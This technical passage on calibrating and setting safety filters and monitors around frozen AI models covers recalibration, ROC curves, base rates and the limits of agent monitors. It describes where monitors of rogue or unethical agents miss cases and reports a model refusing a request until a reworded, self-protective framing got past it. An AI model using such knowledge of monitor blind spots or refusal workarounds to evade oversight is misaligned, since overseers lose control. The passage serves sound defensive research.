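An operator could get the same result by keeping the raw scores and lowering the threshold, for example to 0.03. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel et al., 2025) proves that this works whenever the true frequency never falls as the score rises. It is no easier than recalibrating, because finding the right threshold requires the same estimate of the true frequencies. Recalibrated scores are more convenient if several operators use the same model, because each can calculate its threshold directly from its own losses.

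If a recalibrator gives two different scores the same new value, it can lose information, as merging the low and medium levels did. Isotonic regression, a common method that fits a rising step function to the data, can produce such ties.

Some models also rank answers in the wrong order. For example, answers scored 0.7 may be harmful more often than answers scored 0.9. A recalibrator that swaps these scores improves the curve obtained by moving a threshold along the score. It still can't beat the best curve possible with the original score, because a filter could already block the answers scored 0.7 before those scored 0.9.

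### How much a decision gains

A large calibration error doesn't always mean a large loss. The table shows where the example's miscalibration lies and where recalibration saves anything.

| Suspicion | Share of answers | Raw score | True probability | Contribution to miscalibration | Loss saved by recalibrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64% | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.0000 | 0 |
| Medium | 21% | 0.05 | 0.143 | 0.0018 | 0.12 |
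| High | 15% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.0060 | 0 |

High answers account for about three quarters of the miscalibration, but correcting their score from 0.20 to 0.40 changes no decision, since the filter blocks them either way. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the general formula. Let $t$ be the correct threshold and $L$ the sum of the losses from a miss and from a needless block. Recalibration then saves

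$$L\sum_{s} P(s)\,|C(s)-t|,$$

where the sum includes only those scores $s$ for which the raw score and the true frequency $C(s)$ fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Here that means only the medium answers, and the saving is 11 × 0.21 × (1/7 − 1/11) = 0.12.

The cost of grouping loss is harder to calculate because it depends on which answers lie on the wrong side of the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive bounds from the variance $V$ of the true risk among answers with the same score. Per answer with that score, perfect knowledge of $Q$ would save at most

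$$\tfrac12 L\left(\sqrt{V+(C-t)^2}-|C-t|\right).$$

For the medium answers, $V$ is 2/49, and the upper bound averaged over all answers is 0.18. The true saving from knowing the topic is 0.14. The lower bound is zero, because $V$ could be this large even if every answer were on the same side of the threshold. Grouping loss matters most when $C$ is close to $t$, because even small differences in risk then change which decision is best.

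Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested these formulas on hate-speech detection. They used six pretrained models and 14 datasets, and varied the relative weights of the two errors to produce 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. They tried nine ways of improving the decisions on each combination. Five were recalibration methods, and the other four used the model's internal representation of the text: retraining the last layer, two kinds of additional classifier, and a method that recalibrates separately in different regions of the input.

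The estimated gain from recalibration closely matched the actual gain from isotonic regression, with a squared correlation of 0.88. Standard measures of calibration error predicted that gain very poorly. Combining the recalibration estimate with an estimate of the grouping loss predicted the gain from retraining the last layer well, with a squared correlation of 0.83. The squared correlation was 0.6 for the recalibration estimate alone and at most 0.2 for the standard measures.

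More sophisticated recalibration didn't improve on isotonic regression, which gave larger gains than the other four recalibration methods and ran at least ten times as fast. Retraining the last layer and adding a classifier did better than any recalibration, as expected if the remaining loss was grouping loss. But they could be very slow, and one of the added classifiers took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

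### Recalibrating language models

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) shows the same division in language models. Igoe, Grand and colleagues gave models the results of published experiments and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. Half the hypotheses were true, so always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. Two frontier models from mid-2026, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, had worse scores than this.

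The researchers then applied Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by one constant and adds another. They fitted the constants on half the data and applied them to the other half. They measured ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a true hypothesis gets a higher probability than a false one.

| Model | Brier score before | Brier score after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
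|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 | 0.658 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 | 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3, retrained as a classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 | 0.819 |

The Brier scores of the models without special training fell sharply, while the ranking barely changed, and only because the two halves of the data had slightly different constants. Part of the initial error may come from the test's artificial 50:50 balance, which the models had no basis for predicting. But telling them to start from 50% improved calibration only modestly and made the ranking worse.

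The last row gives a rough idea of the grouping loss. The retrained model received the same evidence as Opus 5 and achieved a Brier score of 0.171, so at least 0.029 of Opus 5's loss after Platt scaling was avoidable. Platt scaling had left little miscalibration, so nearly all of the 0.029 must be grouping loss, which no function of Opus 5's stated probability can remove.

The theory describes the best possible recalibrator, but a real one can do harm. Feng and colleagues tested six common recalibration methods on four language models' forecasts of rain and Bitcoin prices. Their informativeness gap measures how much worse off a user who takes each forecast at face value could be with the recalibrated forecasts than with the raw ones. The gap exceeded 0.05 in nearly half of the cases after temperature scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by a single constant, and in roughly 30% after histogram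 binning, which replaces all the scores in a range with one value. Several methods made decisions worse in many cases even though they reduced the calibration error.

The designs of these two methods suggest why. Temperature scaling can't move a forecast across 50%, so it can't correct a model that is too pessimistic about everything. Histogram binning merges scores that may call for different decisions. All the methods also estimate their corrections from limited data. Feng and colleagues reduced the harm by including the informativeness gap in the fitting objective, which helped temperature scaling most. A simpler option for an operator who knows the losses is to compare the expected loss before and after recalibration on examples not used for fitting.

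A wrapper that averages detectors should recalibrate the result. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that the average of several calibrated forecasts is generally not calibrated.

### Corrections that read more than the score

Some wrappers correct a frozen model's output by using its inputs or internal representations as well as its score. They can reduce grouping loss, but there is a limit to how much loss they can remove. *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models Under Missing Modalities* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves such a limit for models that combine several kinds of input, such as sound and video, and lose some of them in use. Its *Bayes gap* is the difference between the frozen model's prediction and the best prediction from the inputs that remain. For squared error and the usual classification loss, a correction computed from those inputs can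 remove only the loss due to this gap. If the gap is zero, no such correction lowers the expected loss, however inaccurate the model is.

Under the Brier score, the Bayes gap adds a loss of $E[(S-Q)^2]$, which equals miscalibration plus grouping loss. A recalibrator that uses only the score can remove the miscalibration, while a corrector that uses all the available inputs can in principle remove both.

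To test the theorem, Pham Cong and colleagues built 12 artificial classification problems, and the uncorrected model was about 65% accurate on each. Most of its errors came from systematic bias in the model on some problems and from ambiguous inputs on others. The gain from correction had a 0.99 correlation with the size of the Bayes gap. Correction raised accuracy by 11 percentage points where bias dominated and not at all where ambiguity did. A model's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a wrapper can improve it.

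In tests on nine combinations of real frozen models and datasets, correction improved average performance on every benchmark, by 1 to 19 percentage points. But even with a gate that applied a correction only when it seemed likely to help, 17% to 32% of the applied corrections noticeably increased the loss on individual predictions.

Another example comes from image search, where a frozen model represents each query as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. *SPARC* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to adjust the embedding of an incomplete query, based only on the embedding itself. Given complete captions from the Flickr30K dataset as queries, the frozen model ranks the right image first 59% of the time.

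| Words deleted from the caption | Right image first, frozen model | Right image first, with SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 41.2% | 51.8% |
| 50% | 23.9% | 32.7% |
| 75% | 9.3% | 12.9% |

Some of the information that seems lost is still in the embedding. In a related test, Mao and colleagues removed half of each query, considering only queries whose full versions had found the right match and had an identifiable subject. In 22% to 31% of cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of query, the incomplete query no longer found the match, but a simple classifier could still identify the subject from the embedding. An adjustment can use such traces but can't restore details that left none, and SPARC remains far below the result for complete captions when three quarters of the words are missing.

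### Getting a model to abstain

Language models often output a guess when they haven't learned a fact. A wrapper can replace a doubtful answer with "I don't know", but only if the model's scores differ between the facts it has learned and the facts it hasn't.

Consider two models that each answer 60% of questions correctly. Model A claims 90% confidence in every answer. Model B claims 95% confidence in half of its answers, which are right 90% of the time, and 85% in the other half, which are right 30% of the time. If a wrong answer gives a loss of 3 and withholding a correct one gives a loss of 1, a wrapper should withhold any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right.

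Both models are overconfident, so a wrapper that relies on their stated confidence passes every answer, for an expected loss of 1.2. Recalibration shows that each of model A's answers has a 60% chance of being right, so the wrapper withholds them all. This lowers the loss to 0.6 but makes the model useless. With model B, the wrapper withholds only the half of the answers less likely to be right. Wrong answers fall from 40% of questions to 5%, correct answers fall from 60% to 45%, and the loss is 0.3. A test that counted only wrong answers would rank model A first because it gives no answers, just as it would favor a guard that refuses every request.

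How a model is asked for its confidence can also limit the wrapper. Igoe and colleagues found that models that wrote their probabilities as text used fewer than 100 distinct values in more than 13,000 forecasts. If a model outputs "80%" both for facts it reliably gets right and for facts it gets right only some of the time, a wrapper that receives only that figure can't tell them apart.

An agent can abstain by asking the user before it acts. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that predict the results of actions on websites can also decide whether to carry out an action, ask for clarification or block it. One frozen model approved fewer than 0.1% of unsafe actions. It blocked nearly all the actions it should have blocked, but it never asked for clarification when it should have.

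Hu and colleagues then recalibrated the scores that two other models, whose decisions had deteriorated after fine-tuning, gave to the three options. They did not change the weights further. Recalibration recovered much of the overall quality of the decisions, though how much varied a lot between the two models. The recalibrated scores still did poorly on comparisons within one type of risk and on matched cases that differed in what the user had authorized. This suggests that the scores separated broad types of case but had grouping loss, meaning that they gave similar values to cases that differed only in the authorization.

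### Choosing between recalibration and a better signal

The choice depends on the expected loss with the raw scores, with recalibrated scores, and with recalibrated scores plus any further information available. All three losses are calculated using the operator's own costs and labelled examples from the setting where the wrapper will run. In the example, they are 0.49, 0.37 and 0.23.

If the second figure meets the safety target, the operator can recalibrate or move the threshold. If it doesn't, a more elaborate recalibration method won't help, and they need a better signal. The drop from the second figure to the third is the most the extra information is worth. Here a topic label would be worth buying if it cost less than 0.14 per answer, in the same units as the losses.

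Comparing answers with similar scores, starting near the threshold, can show what information to add. Grouping these answers by topic, user or type of request shows whether some groups are harmful much more often than others. If a group's harm rate puts it on the other side of the threshold, the wrapper should treat that group differently. Finding no such group is weaker evidence, because the harmful answers may differ in a way nobody thought to check.

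An operator needs enough labels, and they have to be recent. In one of Pham Cong and colleagues' tests, a correction based on 60 labelled examples lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The same method raised accuracy by 2.9 points when it used all 3,483 examples. Corrections fitted to one set of missing inputs also failed when the researchers reused them on another. An operator with only a few dozen labels should collect more before trusting a recalibrator or an estimate of what a better signal would save.

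## Setting a filter and measuring what it misses

Once an operator has a signal and knows the true risk behind each of its values, setting the filter means choosing a statistical test between two hypotheses, that an answer is safe and that it is harmful. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful answers the filter blocks, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe answers it blocks. In the worked example, blocking only high-suspicion answers gives a detection rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Blocking medium-suspicion answers as well raises these rates to 0.9 and 0.3.

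### The likelihood-ratio rule

Let $P_1(x)$ and $P_0(x)$ be the probabilities of observing $x$ when the answer is harmful and when it is safe. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a filter that blocks the values of $x$ with the highest likelihood ratios, $P_1(x)/P_0(x)$, detects the largest share of harmful answers possible at its false-alarm rate.

To prove this, let $\phi^*(x)$ be the probability that such a filter blocks $x$. It is 1 when $P_1(x)>cP_0(x)$ and 0 when $P_1(x)<cP_0(x)$, for some cut-off $c\ge 0$. Let $\phi$ be any other filter that reads the same signal. Then

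$$\sum_x \big(\phi^*(x)-\phi(x)\big)\big(P_1(x)-cP_0(x)\big)\ge 0.$$

No term in the sum is negative. When the second factor is positive, $\phi^*(x)$ is 1, so the first factor can't be negative. When the second factor is negative, $\phi^*(x)$ is 0, so the first factor can't be positive. Multiplying out gives $D^*-D\ge c(F^*-F)$, where $D$ and $F$ are the detection and false-alarm rates and the star marks the rates of $\phi^*$. Another filter with the same false-alarm rate therefore can't have a higher detection rate.

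The losses and the base rate determine the cut-off. If a share $\pi$ of answers is harmful and a miss is $\rho$ times as bad as a needless block, the filter should block $x$ when its likelihood ratio exceeds $(1-\pi)/(\pi\rho)$. In the example, the cut-off is 0.9/(0.1 × 10) = 0.9. The ratios for high, medium and low suspicion are 6, 1.5 and 1/7, so the filter blocks high and medium answers, as before.

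An operator who can't quantify the losses can fix the false-alarm rate and accept the detection rate that results. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) do something close to this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for filters that stop a model from helping users with weapons of mass destruction. They set thresholds so that a filter flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Very few ordinary conversations concern such weapons, so the flag rate is roughly the false-alarm rate. In a trial on Anthropic's live traffic, their final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

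### ROC curves and Blackwell dominance

The *ROC curve* is the exogenous information frontier redrawn to show the best detection rate at each false-alarm rate. In the example, with the false-alarm rate first, it runs in straight lines from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.6), to (0.3, 0.9), and to (1, 1). The slopes of the three lines are the likelihood ratios of the three levels. The slope never rises because the best filter blocks the highest ratios first. A measured curve can have a dip. Axelsson (1999) points out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that a detector with such a curve is not optimal, because choosing at random between two of its settings would do better.

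By the imitation argument, if one signal Blackwell-dominates another, its ROC curve is never below the other's. With two states the converse also holds, so comparing the curves is enough to establish dominance. Su (2024) states this version of the theorem in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* and takes the proof from Blackwell and Girshick's textbook.

When an answer is either harmful or harmless, a belief about it is a single number, the probability of harm. Each action's expected loss is a straight line in that probability, and the best action is the one with the lowest line. The lowest achievable loss therefore bends at each threshold where the best action changes. A filter that can pass an answer, add a warning or block it might have two such thresholds. This loss is the sum of a straight-line term and the lowest losses from two-action problems, one for each bend. The straight-line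 term has the same average for every signal, so it doesn't affect which signal is better. A signal's ROC curve determines its lowest average loss in every two-action problem. If one signal's curve is nowhere below another's, it is at least as good in each of these problems, and therefore in the full problem.

This explains why neither of the simplified signals in the example dominates the other. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1, "high or not" detects 60% of harmful answers and "low or not" detects 30%. At a rate of 0.3, they detect 69% and 90% respectively. Their ROC curves cross, and the curve for all three levels lies on or above both. With three or more states, for instance when different harms call for different responses, a single ROC curve is not enough to determine whether one signal dominates another.

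The area under the curve (AUROC) doesn't show such crossings. It is 0.80 for "low or not" and 0.75 for "high or not", but "high or not" has the lower risk floor when a miss is three times as bad as a needless block. Ray found areas from 0.66 to 0.86 among 23 judges of agents' instructions, and argues that a guardrail's target should be a pair of error rates because the area doesn't determine those rates. Even a large family of summary numbers can mislead. Su describes two testing problems, one with normal distributions and one with biased coins. Rényi divergences are a standard family of measures of how far apart two distributions are, and every one of order above 1 is at least as large for the normal distributions as for the coins. But the best test on the coins has a larger gap between its detection and false-alarm rates.

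### Why most flags are false

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common harm is, although the ROC curve does not. Suppose the example's filter checks 10,000 answers and blocks those rated medium or high.

| Harmful answers | Harmful answers blocked | Safe answers blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 2,700 | 25% |
| 100 | 90 | 2,970 | 2.9% |
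| 10 | 9 | 2,997 | 0.3% |

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a flag is correct are the odds of harm before the flag multiplied by $D/F$, which is 3 here. No filter's $D/F$ can exceed the signal's largest likelihood ratio, which is 6. With 10% of answers harmful, this means that at most 40% of flags can be correct for any wrapper that reads only the suspicion level. If only one answer in 1,000 is harmful, $D/F$ must exceed 999 for most flags to be correct.

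A filter can be worth using even if most of its flags are false. When a miss is ten times as bad as a needless block, blocking three safe answers to stop one harmful one reduces the total loss. But the best threshold for the likelihood ratio depends on the base rate. If the share of harmful answers falls from 10% to 1%, the threshold rises to 9.9, and the best filter passes everything, for an expected loss of 0.10. Keeping the old filter would give an expected loss of 0.31, about three times as much as using no filter.

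Axelsson made the base-rate argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. Even if the detector catches all 20, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 adds about 10 false alarms, so only two thirds of the alarms are real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Raising the detection rate helps little by comparison, so Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

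The same arithmetic applies to monitors for AI agents. *StepShield* (2026) tests detectors of rogue agents on a set of runs, 8.1% of which are rogue. A language-model judge detects 95.4% of the rogue runs and raises false alarms on 5.6% of the others, so about 60% of its alerts are correct. In 1,000 runs, that means about 77 correct alerts and 51 false ones. A guard that matches fixed patterns detects 86% of the rogue runs, but it also flags 78% of the others, so only 9% of its alerts are correct.

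*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a harder task, in which monitors see an agent's preparatory steps and predict whether it will go on to do something unethical. When 8% of cases were unethical, every flag from GPT-5.4 was correct, but it missed 31% of the unethical cases. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its flags were false. None of the seven models in this comparison both missed at most 25% of the unethical cases and had at least 70% of its flags correct. The 8% is an estimate of the share of user queries that are malicious, which the benchmark uses because the rate of misbehaviour by agents is unknown.

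False alarms also distort estimates of how much harm there is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of content breaks a policy, a labeller with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about as many false alarms as correct flags. Counting its flags would nearly double the estimated rate of violations.

### A filter at two settings

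Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a filter decides whether the agent may run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the filter's two stages. The first stage decides quickly and is instructed to err towards blocking. The second reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, using written reasoning. Both read the same user messages and tool calls.

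| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, then among 100,000 commands the first stage alone would correctly flag 93 and wrongly flag about 8,500. Both stages together would correctly flag 83 and wrongly flag about 400. The share of flags that are correct would rise from 1% to 17%, but ten more dangerous commands would run. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the true two-stage miss rate, measured at 17%, could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

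Users who approve commands by hand also face the base-rate problem, because nearly all the requests they see are harmless. Axelsson predicted that people would learn to ignore alarms that are mostly false, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that supports this. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the filter blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual.

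Error rates from a fixed set of examples don't show what an agent does after a block. Ray compared an agent's runs under attack with a filter and without one. One filter cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a second comparison, on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the filter and 5 only with it. Blocking had changed what the agent did next. Ray also proves that two systems can have the same ROC curve, and behave identically when nothing is blocked, yet need different amounts of blocking to be safe. Measuring an agent's filter therefore requires runs in which the filter blocks actions.

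### The limit on balanced accuracy

In terms of the detection and false-alarm rates, balanced accuracy is

$$\text{BA}=\tfrac12\big(D+1-F\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(D-F).$$

Suppose the filter blocks the values in a set $B$. Then $D-F$ equals $P_1(B)-P_0(B)$, the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The *total variation distance* between the distributions, $\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$, is the largest such difference, so

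$$\text{BA}\le\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1).$$

A filter that blocks every value with a likelihood ratio above 1 reaches the bound. A randomized filter can't do better, because its balanced accuracy is an average of the balanced accuracies of deterministic filters. In the example, blocking medium and high answers gives $D-F=0.9-0.3=0.6$, which is the total variation distance, so no wrapper that reads only the suspicion level can have a balanced accuracy above 0.8.

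Balanced accuracy treats harmful and safe answers as equally common and both errors as equally bad, so it is a poor guide to setting a filter. The first stage of Anthropic's filter alone scores 92.5%, slightly better than the 91.3% of both stages together, but it produces 21 times as many false alarms. Balanced accuracy is more useful for measuring how much of the available signal a monitor uses, because the bound gives a fixed standard for comparison.

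### The Oversight Gap

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) compares language-model monitors with this bound. The *oversight gap* is the bound minus a monitor's balanced accuracy. Measuring the gap requires knowing the total variation distance, which is nearly impossible to determine for real text, so Xu built a task with a known distance.

The monitors guard an online service that many customers share. They must decide from one request and one reply whether the reply exposed another customer's data. The test covers 40 kinds of personal data, each with a pool of four equally plausible values. For each trial, Xu draws two values from a pool and randomly assigns one to the user and the other to another customer. A clean reply states the user's own value, and a leak states the other customer's. The stated value has the same distribution in both cases, so the total variation distance is zero and no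 monitor can do better than 50% on average.

Xu then makes some leaks detectable. With probability $\lambda$, the leaked value comes from the pool for a different kind of data, which produces replies such as "your delivery address is O+". Clean replies never contain such mismatches, so the total variation distance is exactly $\lambda$ and the bound is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\lambda$. A 20-line program that checks whether the value is in the right pool reaches the bound at every $\lambda$.

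Xu tested nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At $\lambda=0$ all nine scored at chance, which is the best possible result. At $\lambda=1$, where the simple program scores 100%, they averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. More capable models did not have noticeably smaller gaps, but with nine models only a strong relationship would have shown up.

Most of the gap came from the instructions. Xu added a rule to block the reply if the value was the wrong kind for the requested field. Among the seven models tested with and without the rule, average balanced accuracy at $\lambda=1$ rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap. At $\lambda=0$ it stayed at chance (50.3% without the rule and 49.2% with it), because no instruction can help when the two distributions are identical.

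In the original prompt, a "privacy safety monitor" only had to decide whether the session was safe to release. A model could have detected that O+ is not an address and classified it as a harmless mistake, so the added rule may have clarified the task more than it improved the models' attention. Xu also limited these verdicts to 40 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of what a current reasoning model with clear instructions would miss.

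### Three sources of error

Xu divides a monitor's error into three parts. Let $H$ be a class of monitors with some shared limitation, such as all those that know only in general terms what addresses and blood types look like. Let $\mathrm{TV}_H$ be the largest difference between detection and false-alarm rates that any monitor in the class can reach. Then

$$1-\text{BA}=\underbrace{\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12(\mathrm{TV}-\mathrm{TV}_H)}_{\text{knowledge}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}_H-\text{BA}}_{\text{utilisation}}.$$

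The irreducible part is the error that even the best possible monitor would make with the same input. The knowledge part comes from the monitor lacking information about how harmful and safe cases differ, and the utilisation part comes from it failing to use the information it has.

To isolate the role of knowledge, Xu put one particular value from the correct pool in every leak and kept it out of clean replies. The total variation distance was again 1, and a monitor given that value would have scored 100%. But the value didn't look wrong, and both the models and the program that checks the pool scored at chance.

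| Leaked value | Irreducible | Knowledge | Utilisation | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as clean values | 50 points | 0 | 0 | A new input |
| One particular value of the right kind | 0 | 50 points | about 0 | Facts about what leaks look like |
| Value of the wrong kind | 0 | 0 | 39 points | Better instructions, or a simple program |

An engineer can't fix an irreducible error by rewriting the prompt or buying a stronger model, since the missing fact is not in the input. Labelled examples of past leaks may be enough to fix a knowledge error. A utilisation error calls for a different procedure, which isn't always easy to find. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in auto mode appear to be utilisation errors. The filter correctly identified the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, for example by taking "Clean up the PR" as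 permission to overwrite a shared code history. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The total variation distance is unknown outside artificial tasks, but it is at least $2b-1$ if any detector reaches a balanced accuracy of $b$ on the same input. An engineer can therefore train a classifier on labelled transcripts and compare it with the monitor in use. If the classifier reaches 90% balanced accuracy and the monitor 65%, at least 25 percentage points of the monitor's error are avoidable. A classifier's failure is much weaker evidence that the distance is small, because a better classifier might succeed.

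### Imagined and executed second runs

When the two distributions are identical, a monitor needs another input. For leaks between customers, the operator can get that input by repeating the request after changing the other customers' data. If the stated value changes, the reply depended on data it should not have used.

Xu tested whether a model could get the same benefit by imagining the second run. The table shows the average balanced accuracy of a rule that blocks if the stated value differs between the runs, or from the user's true value. The results cover nine models, except in the last row, which covers six.

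| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
| An executed second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

Blackwell's theorem predicts the result for imagined runs. A model generates the imagined run from the transcript, so the run is a garbling of the transcript and can't add information about the leak. The models' predicted value also matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, because they mostly repeated the value they were shown. Guessing at random among the four values would match 25% of the time. When Xu offered the option "cannot verify", the only correct answer here, the models chose it in 12.6% of cases.

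The other rows show that having the information isn't enough. With the user's true value but no rule, the models averaged 68.2%, and one scored at chance. The rule alone had no effect, but the models scored perfectly when given both the rule and the true value.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, found a similar pattern with an assistant that schedules meetings. The assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If it offers different times depending on whether a busy slot is a confidential interview, it leaks the reason, although each offer looks proper by itself. They prove that a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind. Nine language models nearly always approved the actions when they saw them one at a time, but flagged the violation when they saw a run with the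 interview and a run without it together. None of the six commercial and research guardrails they surveyed compares runs.

That proof concerns monitors that never raise false alarms, and a single run can still be useful without meeting that standard. As Xu points out, a transcript can be far more likely with a leak than without one, even if it doesn't prove a leak occurred. For example, a blood type in the address field could be an innocent error, but it is good evidence of a leak.

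### Narrow and broad comparisons

Models often word the same answer differently, so two runs can differ without any leak. Xu therefore told monitors to compare only the stated value. If each run leaks the value of a customer chosen at random from a pool of four, the leak goes unnoticed only when every run shows the same value, which has probability $4^{1-k}$ for $k$ runs. The ideal balanced accuracy is then 87.5% for two runs and 99.2% for four. The monitors scored 88.4% and 99.3%.

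Random behaviour can greatly increase the number of runs the comparison needs. If a leak only shifts the probabilities of replies that occur anyway, no finite number of runs proves it. Detecting a shift with a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, so a shift of 0.01 needs about 100 times as many as a shift of 0.1.

Comparing only one value also leaves other parts of the reply unchecked. Xu added to the replies a passing mention of a second detail that could also leak.

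| Comparison | Leaks found in the main value | Leaks found in the other detail | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated value only | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Any difference | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

Suppose the monitor compares a set of details. Let $P$ be the probability that a leak falls in this set, and $\beta$ the probability that none of the compared details changes for a harmless reason. The monitor's balanced accuracy is then $\tfrac12(1+P\beta)$. Adding a detail involves a trade-off because it raises $P$ but lowers $\beta$.

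For example, suppose a reply has ten details, a leak is equally likely in each, and each changes harmlessly in 20% of reruns. Comparing all ten details gives a balanced accuracy of 55%, and comparing four or five gives the best result, 58%. If the rate of harmless changes falls to 2%, comparing all ten gives 91%. Reducing harmless variation therefore helps much more than choosing which details to compare, and an engineer can often reduce it by comparing extracted facts instead of wording. The formula assumes that the details vary independently, which may not be true of real replies.

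### A flaw in the benchmark and other limits

In Xu's first version of the task, a monitor could beat chance by blocking large values, so the total variation distance was not zero. Xu had written one pair of values by hand for each kind of data. In 25 of the 28 pairs that had a natural order, the other customer's value was the larger, higher or later one. A split this lopsided would arise at random about 3 times in 100,000. Two frontier language models had nonetheless classified all 40 pairs as impossible to tell apart.

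Drawing the values at random fixed the flaw and overturned three of Xu's findings. One model that had seemed impossible to help rose to 79%. Reasoning, which had appeared harmful, turned out to help. The average score of models that had the true value but no rule fell from 90% to 68.2%, because they had been exploiting the size of the numbers. Anyone who claims that an input contains no signal should prove it from how the data arise, or at least run simple statistical tests for leftover patterns.

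Xu repeated the second-run experiment on *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with whatever opinion a user expresses. Monitors again scored at chance with a single transcript or an imagined second run. With an executed second run that used the opposite opinion, plus the rule, they averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%, and the rule lowered GPT-4o's score from 99% to 89%. When transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of the seven models tested lost up to 39 points, while the others held steady or improved. An operator can't assume that a procedure that works for one property, model or transcript length will work for another.

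The main experiments cover one property and 40 small sets of invented data. Xu also reproduced the pattern on replies from a real flaw in server software, where one transcript gave 51% and a second run with the rule gave 92.6%. The personal data in those replies were also artificial. The models tested are far behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may well close most of the gap at $\lambda=1$ without extra instructions. At $\lambda=0$ they will stay at 50% however capable they become, because that limit follows from the data alone.

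## Checking who reads the output and what the wrapper can compute

The risk floor is the loss that an ideal reader would incur. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) state Blackwell's theorem in *Multi-agent decision making* as a claim about what every Bayesian agent prefers. Such an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action, however much calculation that requires. Applying the theorem to safety also assumes that the reader wants to avoid harm and that nobody else reacts to what the reader knows. Any of these assumptions can fail in a real system, and the consequences for a wrapper depend on which one fails.

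### Readers who want to do harm

The imitation argument behind Blackwell's theorem holds for any loss, including an attacker's. A wrapper that removes information from an answer therefore never makes it more useful to the attacker, and often makes it less useful. The same argument applies to every other reader, so this defence can also hurt legitimate users.

How much each reader loses from a deletion depends on the decision they face. Suppose an answer about a dangerous chemical reaction lists the substances that react and the proportions that make the reaction violent. A warehouse manager deciding what to store apart needs only the list of substances, so she loses nothing if the proportions are deleted. An attacker also needs the proportions, and so does a licensed fireworks maker. If a legitimate user's decision depends on the same details as the attacker's, any deletion that hurts one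 also hurts the other.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) applies this idea to *dual-use* questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. One example question, about a material common in fireworks, could come from a hobbyist, a physics student or someone planning an attack. The paper describes training a model to answer such questions at a high level and withhold the dangerous details. It reports that the resulting model is safer on dual-use questions and much more helpful than one trained to refuse. The method changes the model's weights, so it isn't a wrapper, but a wrapper could delete the same kinds of detail from a frozen model's answers.

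### Context that an attacker can copy

A wrapper could try to give full answers only to legitimate users instead of removing details for everyone. But if it has to recognize those users by what they write, an attacker can write the same things. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give an everyday example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. Claude Opus 5.5 refused when they asked for ways to make a coworker unhappy, but it listed tactics with examples after they wrote that they suspected a coworker of planning this against them and wanted to be prepared. Anyone who wants to use the tactics can send the second request.

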